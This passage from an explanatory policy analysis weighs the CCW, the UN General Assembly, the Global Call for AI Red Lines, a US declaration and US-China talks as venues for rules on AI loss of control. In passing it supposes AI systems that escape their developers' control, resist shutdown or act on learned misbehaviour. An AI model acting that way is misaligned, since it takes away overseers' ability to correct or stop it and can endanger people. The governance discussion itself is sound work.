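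The other argument for using this forum is that the parties have already endorsed language on anticipating and limiting a weapon's effects, on changes to its mission and on switching it off. Negotiators elsewhere would have to secure agreement on each of these again. Paragraph 32 can be read in several ways, but a group with a mandate to specify how IHL applies could choose one. For example, it could state that a commander may rely on test results only for conditions like those in the tests.

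### Why the forum may not be enough

The obvious objection to relying on the CCW is that it decides by consensus. It last restricted a kind of weapon in 1996; the later Protocol V covers explosive remnants of war. At the 2006 Review Conference, South Korea's delegate regretted that the parties "were not really even willing to negotiate" on mines other than anti-personnel mines, according to a United Nations record. Another attempt, on cluster munitions, failed in 2011. Even routine meetings have become fragile. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

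Consensus also affects the content of any text that passes. In a working paper that 日本時事新聞 summarises, the ICRC observed that the group had confirmed only general principles and had not agreed on specific prohibitions or restrictions. The ICRC listed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons among the open issues, although many states supported such a ban. Any rule aimed at learned misbehaviour would face the same difficulty, since a single state could remove it in the final week.

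The mandate is a separate limit because it covers only lethal autonomous weapons in armed conflict. Even if every party wanted to regulate a general-purpose model that escaped its developer's control, the group could not do so without new instructions. It could regulate the point at which an army connects such a model to weapons. That would be worthwhile, but the model's training is over by then, and the army may know little about it.

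A new protocol could also take years to enter into force. If the group recommends one in 2028, the parties will still have to adopt it, and 20 of them will have to accept it. Protocol V took three years from adoption to entry into force. At that rate, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would take effect in late 2031, and only for the states that had joined it.

### Proposals for where to deal with loss of control

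Some proposals would address the risk within the CCW. Russia tried to restore the 2019 passage, which would have put the words "loss of control" into the elements, although only as a risk to consider. The ICRC (2026) went further in its statement after the Review Conference. According to 日本時事新聞, it said there were signs that AI could act beyond the control of its developers and users, and renewed its call for a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban would link the wider concern about AI directly to a rule on weapons. It would also suit learned misbehaviour better than a duty to investigate violations, because it applies before any harm occurs.

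Since 2024 the General Assembly has had a separate line of work on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. This work can proceed without consensus and can include systems that paragraph 25 leaves out, such as models that recommend targets to an officer. A section on loss of control in a resolution could therefore cover cyber agents and planning software as well as munitions. But the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, so it would be a better place to define the problem and compare experience than to impose duties.

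More than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates, made a broader proposal in September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Launching it during the General Assembly's annual high-level week, they asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. The examples published with the call included limits on autonomous weapons and a ban on AI systems that people cannot shut down after losing control of them. Under the proposal, one agreement on AI would cover both. This would avoid the gap between military and civilian rules, but states would have to settle far more at once.

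The United States led a smaller effort in 2023, a political declaration on military AI that more than 50 states have endorsed. It asks them to adopt safeguards against failures, including the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Unlike most of the CCW text, these safeguards cover the recalled drone whether or not it attacks anyone. The declaration is not binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

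The United States and China could also deal with part of the problem between themselves. In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to American officials, Donald Trump and Xi discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the Review Conference. The two governments could agree to warn each other about a runaway weapon without first defining LAWS for 128 states. The warning would be most useful in the first minutes, when the other side has to decide whether it is under attack.
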